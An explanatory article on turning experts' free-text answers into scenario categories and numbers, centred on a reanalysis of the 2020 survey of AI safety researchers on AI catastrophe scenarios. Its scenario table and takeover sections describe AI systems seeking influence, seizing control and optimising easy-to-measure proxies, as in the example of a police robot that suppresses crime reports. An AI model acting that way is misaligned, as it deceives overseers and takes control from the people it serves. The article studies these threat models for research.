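# Building scenario categories from experts' written answers in catastrophe surveys

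## How written answers become categories and numbers

Human extinction has never happened, and neither has a worldwide disaster from artificial intelligence, so nobody can work out how likely they are from past cases. Estimates rest largely on expert judgement, which researchers collect through surveys in a process called elicitation. They usually ask for a probability, and some also ask how the disaster would happen, which respondents answer in a sentence or paragraph of their own. The research team then sorts these answers into categories such as "war" or "accident" and reports a number for each, which involves several decisions that the experts did not make.

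Suppose an expert is asked how AI could cause a catastrophe and writes, "AI-run markets collapse, states blame each other and go to war." One reader files the answer under accident, because nobody wanted the markets to fail. Another files it under war, because the war kills people. A third reasons that people had handed the markets to systems they could not stop in time, and files it under loss of control. All three have understood the answer, but the first sorts by how the disaster starts, the second by how people die, and the third by who was in charge.

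Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, had the same problem when sorting public forecasts of US elections by candidate, outcome and probability. In 2020 the politician Stacey Abrams wrote that Donald Trump "will likely not win". A coder can record that as a likely defeat or as an unlikely win, and both are correct. Baden and colleagues distinguish such interchangeable codings from two other sources of disagreement: texts that give too little information and texts that carry several meanings at once. The markets answer has both of these problems, because it doesn't say whether anyone could have switched the systems off and it describes a crash and a war together.

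### Coding, step by step

Coding means assigning each free-text answer to one or more categories. DeJonckheere, Chuisano and colleagues (2026), in *Team-Based Analysis of Large-Scale Qualitative Data*, describe how they do this for MyVoice, a text-message poll of about 800 Americans aged 14 to 24 that collects about 3,000 open answers a week. The polls are about health and social issues, but the answers pose the same difficulty as experts' scenarios because many contain several ideas.

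At least two team members start by separately reading a sample of about 100 answers per question, each listing the ideas that recur. They compare lists and draft a shared set of categories. Then they write the codebook, which lists the categories and the rules for what belongs in each. Every entry has a label, a definition and an example answer, and some teams add a note of what to leave out. That note would be especially useful for a category like "war", where coders have to decide whether to count a cyberattack, or a war that AI made more likely but a government chose to start.

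Once the codebook is ready, two people code all the answers separately. Some teams now give part of this work to a language model. DeJonckheere and colleagues use an ordinary spreadsheet with one row per respondent and one column per category, and each coder types a 1 wherever the answer contains that category's idea. A formula flags the cells where the two coders differ. The coders discuss these cells and ask a third team member to review any case they cannot settle.

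In *Changes and interruptions during COVID-19*, a study of 909 people caring for someone with a brain health condition, three pairs of coders each took 50 answers and built a codebook from those 150. They kept adding, amending and merging categories while coding the rest, and logged every change. If coders add a category at answer 600, someone has to reread the first 599 with it in mind, or its count will be too low.

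The amount of text that gets a single code also matters. In *Content Analysis*, a 1996 manual for its own evaluators, the US General Accounting Office (GAO) prefers to code answers to open questions by theme, meaning one assertion about one subject, whether it takes half a sentence or three. GAO considers coding whole texts almost always unreliable. If the markets answer gets only one code, the coder has to guess whether the respondent cared about the crash or the war, whereas coding by theme records both.

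### Where the categories come from

A team can draw its categories from the answers. Hsieh and Shannon (2005), in *Three Approaches to Qualitative Content Analysis*, consider this appropriate where little theory exists. In their hypothetical example, a researcher interviews hospice patients about their emotions. She reads three or four transcripts, drafts codes, applies them to the remaining transcripts and then recodes the first few. She does not impose her own scheme on the patients, but she may miss an important category if she understands their situation poorly.

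The team can instead fix the categories beforehand. When GAO investigated alleged censorship at the military newspaper *Stars and Stripes*, its evaluators sorted news stories into AIDS, the Iran-contra affair, strategic issues, the 1988 presidential campaign and "other". They chose the named topics because the investigation was about politically sensitive news. Stories on topics they had not thought of went into "other". A fixed list also makes it easy to compare sets of texts, as GAO did with the paper's European and Pacific editions.

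Researchers often combine the two approaches. In another of Hsieh and Shannon's hypothetical studies, the researcher starts from the five stages of grief in Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's model and adds a new code for whatever does not fit. In *Development and Evaluation of a University-Based External Coaching Program*, a study of support for behavioural health work in schools, the evaluators set only a broad framework in advance, and two coders drew the detailed codes from the interviews. Hsieh and Shannon warn that researchers who start from theory come to the text with a strong bias and are more likely to find evidence that supports the theory than evidence that contradicts it. Respondents can also pick up cues from follow-up questions that name the expected categories.

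A team running a catastrophe survey has good reason to combine preset categories with new ones drawn from the answers. Earlier writing supplies categories such as accident, misuse and war, and using them lets the team compare its results with older ones. But an answer about markets might be the first sign of a category that nobody has named yet, such as "automated systems set off a human conflict". A coder who already has a column for war will probably put a 1 in it and miss the new category.

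### Exclusive and exhaustive categories

Categories are exclusive if no answer belongs in more than one of them, and exhaustive if every answer belongs in at least one. GAO requires both. In the newspaper study, "other" made the list of topics exhaustive. The evaluators also classified each story's image of the military as negative, neutral, positive or "mixed". Without "mixed", some stories would not have fit a single category. In a catastrophe survey, the "other" option is the catch-all category, which covers every scenario the list does not name. It makes the list exhaustive, but its presence and wording also affect the probabilities people give.

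Free-text answers about catastrophes rarely fit only one category, so a team that wants exclusive categories needs a priority rule. Coding by the first event in the chain would put the markets answer under accident, while coding by whatever kills people would put it under war. Both rules are defensible, and across a few hundred answers they could produce quite different rankings of what experts fear.

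The alternative is to let categories overlap where the answers do. DeJonckheere and colleagues describe a poll that asked young people whether they would rather see a doctor by phone or by video, and why. Each answer got only one code for preference (video, phone, either, neither, don't know) but could get several for reasons, such as "better communication" and "natural or real". A catastrophe codebook could likewise have one set of mutually exclusive codes for how the disaster starts and another for how people die. The markets answer would then be coded as an accident in the first set and a war in the second, so coders would not have to choose between them. Baden and colleagues note that coders agree much more when they code the parts separately than when they code a whole complex scenario at once. The drawback is that the codes depend on each other, as with Abrams's forecast, where the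 code for the outcome determines the code for the probability.

### Coder agreement

Researchers check a codebook by measuring coder agreement: how often two people, coding the same answers separately, choose the same category. The raw percentage is misleading, because two people who code at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for that:

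κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 100 answers and decide whether each one describes loss of control. A kappa of 1 means they agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| **Coder A: no** | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

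The two coders agree on 35 + 45 = 80 answers, so observed agreement is 0.80. Coder A says yes 40% of the time and coder B 50%. If they chose independently at those rates, both would say yes in 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 of cases and both would say no in 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

Baden and colleagues list rules of thumb that range from a lenient 0.4 to a strict 0.8, with 0.67 as a widespread compromise, so 0.60 meets some thresholds but not others. For a survey, the table's row and column totals are more informative because they show how much the results depend on the coder. If coder A had worked alone, the published share for loss of control would have been 40%, compared with 50% for coder B alone.

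Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare scenarios. If two coders both find a scenario in 2 answers out of 100, each finds it in 4 answers where the other does not, and neither finds it in the remaining 90, they agree on 92% of the answers. But they would agree on about 89% by chance, so kappa is only 0.29. A team that reports "92% agreement" for an unusual route to extinction may have two coders who rarely find it in the same answers.

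Standard kappa also assumes exclusive categories. When one answer can get several codes, a team can compute kappa separately for each column, as in the table above, or use a variant designed for multiple codes, such as the one in *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification*.

Agreement between coders does not establish that the categories are the right ones. If a codebook had the rule "if the answer contains the word *war*, code it as war", two coders would reach a kappa close to 1, but every scenario in which war was only the last link of a chain would also be coded as war. GAO calls this systematic error, in which the coders as a group make the same mistake, and points out that it is harder to detect than disagreement because measuring it requires knowing the true codes, which nobody does. Baden and colleagues argue that pressing coders to agree can even make the data worse. Their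 own team added a rule for forecasts like Abrams's, under which a negation that fits either reading belongs to the probability. The rule made agreement possible, but predictions with the same meaning could now get different codes because of slight differences in phrasing. A high kappa is evidence that the rules are clear, but the only way to judge whether they sort answers by something worth knowing is to read the rules and some of the answers.

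### Three percentages that look alike

A sentence such as "war: 40%" can stand for three different quantities. It may be the share of respondents who mention war at all. It may be a conditional probability, the chance that the catastrophe takes the form of war given that some catastrophe has occurred. Or it may be an unconditional probability, the chance that a catastrophe happens and takes that form. The two probabilities are linked by a multiplication:

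P(catastrophe by war) = P(catastrophe) × P(war, given catastrophe)

If an expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 8% and thinks a quarter of that comes from war, the unconditional probability of a catastrophe from war is 2%, and the conditional probability that a catastrophe, if it happens, comes from war is 25%. Neither can be calculated from the share of respondents who mention war. Forty out of a hundred experts might mention war as a minor possibility, while none write down the scenario most of them consider most likely because it seems too obvious.

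The share of respondents who mention a scenario is easy to misread because in ordinary survey work the share of mentions is often the result researchers want. DeJonckheere and colleagues cite a MyVoice study of eating and exercise during the COVID-19 pandemic, which concluded from its coded answers that a third of the sample had tried to control their weight or shape. Those respondents were describing their own behaviour, so counting mentions came close to counting the behaviour. Experts who mention nuclear war in a catastrophe survey are describing a possible event, so the count measures what came to mind. It also depends on how much people wrote, since a longer answer has room for more scenarios.

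### Moving, merging and ruling out

Reclassification means moving an answer, or the probability attached to it, to a different category after the respondent has given it. Suppose an expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and divides it as in the left-hand column below. Of the 4 percentage points under loss of control, 2 belong to the markets scenario.

| Probability, in % | As first coded | Markets scenario moved to accident | Accident and war merged | War ruled out |
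|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 3 | 5 | 5 (with war) | 3 |
| War | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| Loss of control | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Other | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **10** | **10** | **8** |

Moving the markets scenario from loss of control to accident halves the probability assigned to loss of control and makes accident the largest category. The total stays at 10% because the expert's probability for the scenario is the same under either label.

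Merging accident and war also leaves the total unchanged, and here no answer has changed its meaning, but loss of control drops from first place to second. Splitting a category can also change the ranking. If loss of control is divided into a sudden and a gradual version, at 2% each, accident comes first with 3%. "The most likely scenario according to experts" therefore depends partly on how finely the researchers divided each category. GAO advises coding with more categories than the final report needs, because evaluators can combine categories after coding but cannot expand them. A team that coded both versions as "loss of control" has to go back to the original answers to find out which ones were gradual.

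Ruling war out, by contrast, changes the event definition, which is the rule for which outcomes count as the catastrophe. The researchers may decide that states, not AI, cause the deaths in a war, so the war scenarios do not belong in a survey of AI catastrophe. The total then falls from 10% to 8%. The conditional probabilities change too. Loss of control rises from 40% of the total to 50%, although the expert has not revised any estimate. If the team instead decides that a permanent dictatorship with few deaths counts as a catastrophe, the total rises, because it now includes probability that respondents had left out.

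A single word can change how an answer is coded. Baden and colleagues discuss the economist Paul Krugman's forecast that it would be "almost impossible for Trump to win reelection legitimately". If Krugman was thinking of illegitimate methods that were objectionable but legal, a Trump win remained remotely possible and would be coded as a win. If he was thinking of fraud or violence, the result would not be coded as a win, because the coding scheme assumed a legal election.

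### What adds up and what does not

A survey usually summarises many experts' answers in one figure, called an aggregate estimate. The common choices are the mean and the median, which behave differently when someone adds up categories. In this example, three experts give probabilities for two mutually exclusive scenarios.

| Probability, in % | Accident | War | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
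| Expert 2 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Expert 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Mean** | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| **Median** | 1 | 1 | 11 |

The means add up, since 4 + 4 = 8. This always holds for exclusive categories if the same respondents answered every question. If expert 2 had skipped the question about war, the mean for war would have been 1, and the two category means would have summed to 5.

Each scenario has a median of 1%, which would add up to 2%, but the median for either of them is 11%, because two of the three experts are seriously worried, each about a different scenario. Adding medians can also give too high a total. If the experts had answered 6% and 0%, 0% and 6%, and 6% and 6%, the two medians would have added up to 12%, but the median total would have been 6%. Anyone who adds up the published medians of several categories to get an overall risk may therefore get a figure that is far too low or too high.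 Merging two categories requires each respondent's own figures.

When an answer can have several codes, adding the category percentages can count the same respondent more than once. Suppose 40% of respondents mention war, 30% mention accidents and 20% mention loss of control. The share who mention at least one of these could be anywhere from 40%, if everyone who wrote about accidents or loss of control also wrote about war, to 90%, if no answer has more than one of the codes. That range is too wide to be of much use. In general, the combined share lies between the largest single share and the sum of the shares, with a ceiling of 100%, and the same bounds hold for the probabilities of overlapping scenarios. A team that still has its coding spreadsheet can get the exact figure by counting the rows with a 1 for any of the three codes, but readers who have only the published percentages cannot.

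## The 2020 survey of AI safety researchers and its "other" option

In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance which kinds of AI catastrophe they considered most likely. Respondents divided probability among five named scenarios and an "other" option, and could describe in their own words what they meant by "other". "Other" received more probability than any named scenario. When Clarke and a colleague reread the descriptions a year later, they found that some were versions of scenarios already on the list. The scenarios in which AI systems take control account for about half to three quarters of the total probability, depending on how much those answers represented.

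For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) invited 135 people and received 75 replies, a response rate of 56%. Most of those invited worked at leading organisations in the field, such as the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and some worked independently. Because the people invited had already chosen to work on the dangers of AI, the answers cannot be generalised to AI researchers as a whole.

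The answers to all the scenario questions were conditional probabilities. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or some other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and then estimate how likely it was that each scenario had happened. Two respondents could therefore give the same answers even if one considered such a catastrophe almost impossible and the other considered it almost certain.

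### Five scenarios and the rules that separate them

Clarke and his co-authors took the five scenarios from earlier writing because they were the most prominent in discussions of AI risk. The first is named after Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The second and third come from the two halves of AI researcher Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. The survey labeled these two with the essay's part numbers, but the table uses descriptive names.

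| Scenario | What happens | What keeps it apart from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world | There is a single AI system |
| Influence-seeking AIs | Training accidentally produces AIs that seek influence; once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or lose all influence over the future | There are several AI systems |
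| Easy-to-measure goals | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence over the future | Excludes cases where either scenario above also occurs |
| War | AI developments make a war between humans worse, and the war causes the catastrophe | Deliberate human actions are the immediate cause, and without the AI developments there would have been no catastrophe |
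| Misuse | One or more actors cause the catastrophe by misusing AI on purpose | Excludes misuse in a war that would not have occurred without AI developments |

Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the survey, illustrates the third scenario with a police robot ordered to reduce the crime rate. The robot makes crimes as hard as possible to report, so the measured rate falls. If AI systems run most of society this way, the figures keep improving while actual conditions get worse.

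The exclusions in the right-hand column are priority rules, the kind a codebook needs. Under these rules, the answer about AI-run markets that collapse and lead to war would count as war, because the deliberate actions of states are the immediate cause of the deaths. But the rules don't cover some combinations. If a terrorist group deliberately builds a hostile AI that takes over the world, that fits both superintelligence and misuse. If a war that AI helped to start gives influence-seeking AIs the chance to seize control, a respondent has to decide whether the war or the AIs caused the catastrophe.

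In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Schuett later acknowledged limitations "especially with regards to the mutual exclusivity of different scenarios". The authors also regretted the label "Superintelligence", because Bostrom's book of that name contains many scenarios and a respondent who knew it well might have had a different one in mind from the one described.

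### Similar averages from people who disagreed

The median conditional probability for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The means were 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other". An even split over six options would give each 16.7%, so the means for the named scenarios are close to what someone with no opinion might have answered.

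Hardly any individual respondent split their probability evenly across the scenarios, though. Clarke and colleagues report that 96% gave at least one scenario 10% or less, which is less than an even share. 89% did so for at least two scenarios and 64% for at least three. At least one respondent gave 70% or more to each scenario.

For superintelligence, a quarter of the respondents answered 5% or less and another quarter answered 20% or more. The average distance from the mean was 13 percentage points, and across the six options it ranged from 9 to 18. For comparison, Clarke and his co-authors note that the average distance would have been about 28 points if the respondents had formed six equal camps, each putting 100% on a different option. The actual disagreement was therefore around half of what complete polarisation would produce, or somewhat less.

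The respondents did not form obvious camps. When a reader asked whether people who favoured one scenario also tended to favour another, Clarke calculated the correlations and found only weak ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, people in government and policy worried a little more about war and misuse, while people on the technical side worried a little more about AI systems with the wrong goals. The difference was something like 10% versus 15%.

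Respondents also had little confidence in their own estimates. The median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die). The average estimates were similar across scenarios, but respondents disagreed with one another and were unsure, so it would be misleading to say that experts consider all the scenarios about equally likely.

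Conditional probabilities can mislead. For example, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for superintelligence since their first year in the field. Clarke and his co-authors point out that these respondents did not necessarily find the scenario less plausible in itself. They may have decided that some other catastrophe would probably happen first, which would reduce the share left for superintelligence because the shares have to add up to 100%.

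### Rereading the "other" answers

The catch-all category, "other", had the largest share of any option. Some respondents described what they meant by it in the comment field. Clarke and his co-authors found that most of these scenarios had "seen no public write-up" and that the rest had received less attention than the five on the list. They took this as a reason to look for and study further scenarios.

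In September 2021, *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios* introduced two follow-up posts that Clarke wrote with Samuel Martin. Clarke and Martin define an AI takeover as an outcome in which AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. The first three scenarios in the table are takeovers by this definition. The follow-up includes means from a preprint of the full survey paper. These are 16% for superintelligence, 16% for influence-seeking AIs, 18% for easy-to-measure goals, and 49% for the three combined. The mean is 26% for war and misuse together and 25% for "other".

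Clarke and Martin also read the descriptions under "other", and at least a few were explicitly variations on one of the three takeover scenarios. A coder who moves those answers to where they seem to belong raises the takeover share:

takeover share = 49% + *f* × 25%

Here *f* is the fraction of the "other" probability that belongs to takeover variants. The share ranges from 49% if none of it does to 74% (49% + 25%) if all of it does. Some written answers did describe takeover variants, so the share should be at least slightly above 49%, unless the people who wrote them gave "other" no probability. Clarke and Martin judge the true figure to be nearer 50% than 75%, which amounts to guessing that less than half of the "other" probability belongs to takeovers.

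This is compatible with the earlier statement that most of the "other" scenarios had no public write-up. A few out of several dozen can be variants while most are new, and nobody may have written up those variants either. Both statements count descriptions, whereas *f* depends on probability. If one respondent gave "other" 70% and described a takeover, and another gave it 5% and described something new, half of the descriptions would be variants, but that half would carry 93% of the probability.

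Narrowing the range would require a table that links each description to the probability its author gave to "other". To use invented numbers, if 5 of the 25 points came from people who described a takeover, 8 from people who described something else, and 12 from people who wrote nothing, the takeover share would be at least 49 + 5 = 54% and at most 54 + 12 = 66%. Rereading the descriptions could not narrow the range further, because the last 12 points have no text to code. Respondents who described two or three scenarios would add to the uncertainty unless they had also divided their probability among them. Having a second coder sort the descriptions separately would also help, since classifying an answer like "a variation on superintelligence" takes considerable judgement.

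### Why 16, 16 and 18 made 49

The three takeover means add up to 50%, but the follow-up gives 49% for the total. Clarke and Martin attribute the difference to adding the distributions before taking the mean, instead of adding the means. But both methods give the same result when the same people answer every question, so this can explain the gap only if some people skipped a question.

Rounding is enough to explain the gap. For example, means of 15.6%, 15.7% and 17.6% add up to 48.9%, which rounds to 49%, but they would appear as 16%, 16% and 18%, which add up to 50%. Missing answers could also explain it. Respondents were asked not to estimate any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so the three means may come from three different groups of people. A gap of one point is too small to tell which explanation is right.

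The survey post puts the mean for every named scenario between 15% and 18%, so war and misuse should total at least 30%, but the follow-up gives them 26%. That equals 100 − 49 − 25, so Clarke and Martin may have calculated it by subtraction. If war and misuse are 15% each, the six means add up to at least 16 + 16 + 18 + 15 + 15 + 25 = 105%, and rounding can explain at most 3 points of the excess. Unless the preprint used different data from the post, some answers must have been missing or some people's answers did not add up to 100%.

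Skipped questions can easily have this effect. In the following invented example, each respondent's answers add up to 100%, but the means do not.

| Probability, in % | War | Misuse | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | 40 | skipped | 60 | 100 |
| Respondent 2 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| **Mean of the answers given** | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |

The first respondent may well consider misuse possible but have left it inside "other" because the instructions discouraged a separate estimate. If that happened in the real survey, part of the 25% for "other" would belong to listed scenarios that respondents had not thought about for long enough.

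The missing answers also make the upper bound of 74% less certain. If war and misuse really had 30% of the probability, only 70% would be left for takeovers and "other" combined. The two bounds are best read as about half and about 70 to 75%.

Adding medians together can give a different result from taking the median of each respondent's total. The three takeover scenarios each had a median between 10% and 12.5%, which adds up to 30% to 37.5%. But the median of respondents' own totals for the three scenarios was 50%. A reader with only the separate medians would have concluded that most researchers considered takeover the less likely kind of catastrophe.

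### A second reading with different categories

Martin later went back to the same answers for another purpose. Martin (2024), in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, examines catastrophes that result from human decisions about how to use AI, and leaves takeovers out. He had access to all the "other" descriptions, and he lists the recurring themes:

- AI runs critical infrastructure, which becomes fragile and prone to crises.
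- Values, institutions and human abilities gradually erode.
- AI systems pursue the goals people gave them and cause harm that nobody anticipated.
- AI systems make decisions without human oversight, as in a bureaucracy.

Martin used these themes and his wider reading to replace "misuse" and "other" with three new categories, and left "war" unchanged. "Decay" covers cases where AI makes civilisation more fragile or spreads dangerous weapons outside a war. "Totalitarianism" covers permanent, obviously terrible regimes. "Non-anthropocentric disasters" are futures that look acceptable but lack most of the value they could have had, for example because animals or conscious AIs suffer. To place a scenario, a coder first asks whether the catastrophe results from an AI takeover, which would put it outside the scheme, and then whether humans go extinct, whether weapons kill them, and whether this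 happens in a war. If humanity instead survives under a permanent social order, the coder asks whether that order looks dystopian.

The new scheme regroups some of the answers. Martin's version classes a terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus as "decay", whereas the 2020 survey classed it as "misuse". A permanent dictatorship that relies on AI surveillance could have gone under "misuse" in the original survey, and Astral Codex Ten gives it as an example of that category, but Martin found scenarios of this kind under "other". Evidently at least some respondents did not think "misuse" covered a world that is too stable, so the "misuse" figure is probably too low under a broad reading of the category.

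The third theme on the list is directly relevant to the 49% to 74% range, because an AI that pursues a badly chosen goal and causes unforeseen harm sounds very much like the easy-to-measure goals scenario. Martin spreads this theme over several of the new categories. In "Misaligned Metrics", one of the stories under "decay", unreliable AI systems decide who gets welfare payments and give medical advice, while governments are slow to react. Martin says this could lead to the easy-to-measure goals scenario and could develop into a full takeover. If a respondent described the early stages of such a story, the answer could be classified as either a takeover variant or decay, and *f* would depend on which was chosen.

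In 2021 the reader was looking for takeovers and found variants of them, and the 2024 reading, which was about misuse, drew examples of misuse from the answers. Hsieh and Shannon's warning about coders who start from a theory applies to both readings, although both may be fair.

The second reading did not attach the respondents' probabilities to the new categories. Martin rated each scenario from 1 to 10 for plausibility and severity, on the basis of "initial intuition and judgement", and concluded that war was the biggest threat. That is Martin's own ranking, since the respondents gave war about the same probability as the other named scenarios. In summarising their numbers, he also adds up medians, which gives around 40% for war, misuse and "other" combined. The median respondent gave the three takeover scenarios 50%, so for anyone whose answers added up to 100%, the rest should be around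 50% as well. (Martin dates the survey to 2019, but it is the same one.)

### A nuclear war that AI could have prevented

The survey's definition of an AI catastrophe was unusually broad, covering any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* pointed out that this could include catastrophes in which AI played no part. For example, a nuclear war that ended civilisation in 2050, before anyone had built an artificial general intelligence, would technically count if a well-designed AI would have prevented it.

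The authors replied that they "did intend for cases like this to be included", but should have said so in the instructions. Daniel Filan, who took the survey, remembered being unsure whether to count such cases. Another reader objected that the question now mixed the risk of too much AI with the risk of too little. The remedies are opposite, so a combined figure doesn't help anyone decide what to do. The authors answered that both are catastrophes humanity could have avoided by making different decisions about AI, and that they had wanted to know what might go wrong, leaving the remedies to other surveys.

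This is a fair defence of the definition, but it does not fix the numbers if respondents read the definition differently. Respondents who count such wars divide a larger total among the scenarios, so each named scenario gets a smaller share. This is the reverse of the earlier example, where the shares rose when the researchers ruled war out.

Respondents had to put the probability of such a nuclear war under "other". The war scenario requires that the catastrophe would not have occurred without developments in AI, but here the problem is that those developments did not happen. The broad event definition therefore included cases that fit none of the five named scenarios. If 15 of the 75 respondents had each put 20 points on such cases, this alone would have raised the mean for "other" by 4 points.

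Schuett's best guess was that most participants never thought of such cases and that the effect on the results was small, though he granted that it is hard to tell and that Filan's comment suggests the issue was "not irrelevant". He advised readers to treat the results with caution and use them only as a rough guide to the scenarios people find most plausible. His estimate of a small effect seems about right for the named scenarios, where a few broad readings would lower every share slightly. It is less reassuring for "other", because all of those readings would be counted there.

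### From shares to the risk of each scenario

*AI Risk Surveys* (AI Impacts, 2023) notes that the survey was meant to find the most likely scenarios, not to estimate the probability of risks, so converting its shares into absolute risks calls for caution. The unpublished full paper did include an overall estimate. According to Astral Codex Ten, the median respondent put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at about 10%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. A reader might multiply that by the median share of roughly 10% for superintelligence and conclude that experts see a 1% risk of that scenario.

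The multiplication is correct for a single respondent, but it can be badly wrong for a group because the result depends on which people gave which answers. The table shows two versions of three invented respondents. Both versions have the same total risks and the same three shares, but the shares belong to different people.

| Invented respondent | Total risk | Share, version 1 | Risk of scenario, version 1 | Share, version 2 | Risk of scenario, version 2 |
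|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 5% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.2% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 6% | 5% | 0.5% |
| C | 50% | 10% | 5% | 60% | 30% |
| **Median** | 10% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| **Mean** | 20.7% | 25% | 3.7% | 25% | 10.2% |

Multiplying the medians gives 1% in both versions, but the median risk of the scenario is 5% in the first and 0.5% in the second. Using means does not solve the problem, because 20.7% × 25% is 5.2%, while the true means are 3.7% and 10.2%. This kind of error could be large in the real survey, where totals ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Multiplying each respondent's two answers before summarising would avoid it.

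Readers built on the published shares. The maintainer of a database of existential risk estimates added the six medians soon after publication and correctly filed them as conditional estimates. In 2023 another reader, Maxime Riche, matched each scenario to the field of research that might prevent it. His mapping implied that research on cooperation was only about half as important as research on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke doubted that the survey could support such conclusions, because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and one kind of work can reduce several risks at once. Better cooperation, for example, might prevent both a war and a takeover.

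Riche replied that uncertain estimates are still worth using when nothing more reliable exists, and that the overlap between the takeover scenarios and war or misuse did not look large. The exclusion rules give the second point some support. The "other" option is a bigger problem for this kind of calculation, because it has a quarter of the probability and no obvious field of research. Assigning that probability to alignment, to cooperation or to neither can change the comparison more than any overlap between the named scenarios.

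### What has appeared since

In June 2021 the authors published an abbreviated version of the results, offered the full version on request, and wrote that they would "do many things differently" if they ran the survey again. Neither the full paper nor a repeat of the survey with the same questions seems to have come out. Martin's report of October 2024 still refers readers to the 2021 post. Outsiders therefore cannot check how many people skipped each scenario or how much probability respondents assigned to each "other" scenario they described.

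The nearest successor to the 2020 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), set out instead to measure how convincing experts find various threat models (risk scenarios). An expert can find all five scenarios equally convincing, or none of them convincing, whereas conditional probabilities require experts to divide 100% among the scenarios.

A reader of the 2021 post was working on a survey without a fixed list of scenarios. It would ask about separate features, such as how fast AI improves and what kind of technology it uses, with three or four possibilities for each. Software would combine the answers into scenarios. This could uncover combinations nobody had thought to name, but there would be tens of millions of them without likelihood ratings to narrow them down.

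## What experiments show about lists and "other" options

In the 2020 survey, the range of 49% to 74% for AI takeover came from moving probability out of "other" and into the named scenarios. Anyone who reads that range as the experts' view assumes that respondents would have given a scenario the same probability whether they saw it named or had to recall it. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the 1970s, mostly on everyday subjects such as cars and causes of death, by showing different groups different lists of the same possibilities.

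### Room for what nobody thought of

Risk analysts had their own reasons for adding an "other" category. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define a risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario *s* therefore comes with a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the complete set of these triplets:

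R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

They point out that each scenario is really a category. "Pipe break", for instance, covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each causing slightly different damage. They also want the categories to be mutually exclusive.

The definition has a weakness that critics had already found in the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US assessment of nuclear power plants. A reactor can fail in endlessly many ways, so any finite list of scenarios leaves some out. Kaplan and Garrick reply that the same is true of whatever one might build instead of a reactor. But they accept the criticism of the method and add a category, s with the index N + 1, for all scenarios not on the list.

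Adding a residual category makes the list complete by definition, which they admit looks like a logical trick. They defend it on the grounds that it turns a vague worry into a question about a number, which evidence can help answer. One piece of evidence is always available, namely that nothing in the residual category has happened yet. If it had, it would already be on the list.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much evidence that clean record provides. Suppose an engineer considers two rates of unlisted accidents equally likely, one per 100 years of plant operation and one per 10,000 years. If plants have run for a combined 500 years without such an accident, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 0.7%. After only 5 years, it is still 49%.

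AI catastrophes are much closer to the second case, because there have been few years in which one could have happened. None has happened so far, so the record doesn't help to divide the probability between the listed scenarios and "other", and that division has to come from judgement. Kaplan and Garrick hold that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same probabilities. By that standard, a person's probability for a scenario should not depend on whether the survey form lists it.

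### A car that will not start

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used one for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many came from each branch, so that the answers added up to 100. These estimates are conditional probabilities, as in the 2020 survey.

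One group of students saw the full tree. Two other groups saw pruned trees, each missing three of the six named branches. The instructions warned everyone that the categories shown probably did not cover all possibilities. The same three psychologists reprinted the figures two years later in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), the source of the percentages in the table.

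| Share of starting failures, in % | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29 students) | Second pruned tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| *What "other" should have been* | *7.8* | *46.8* | *61.1* |

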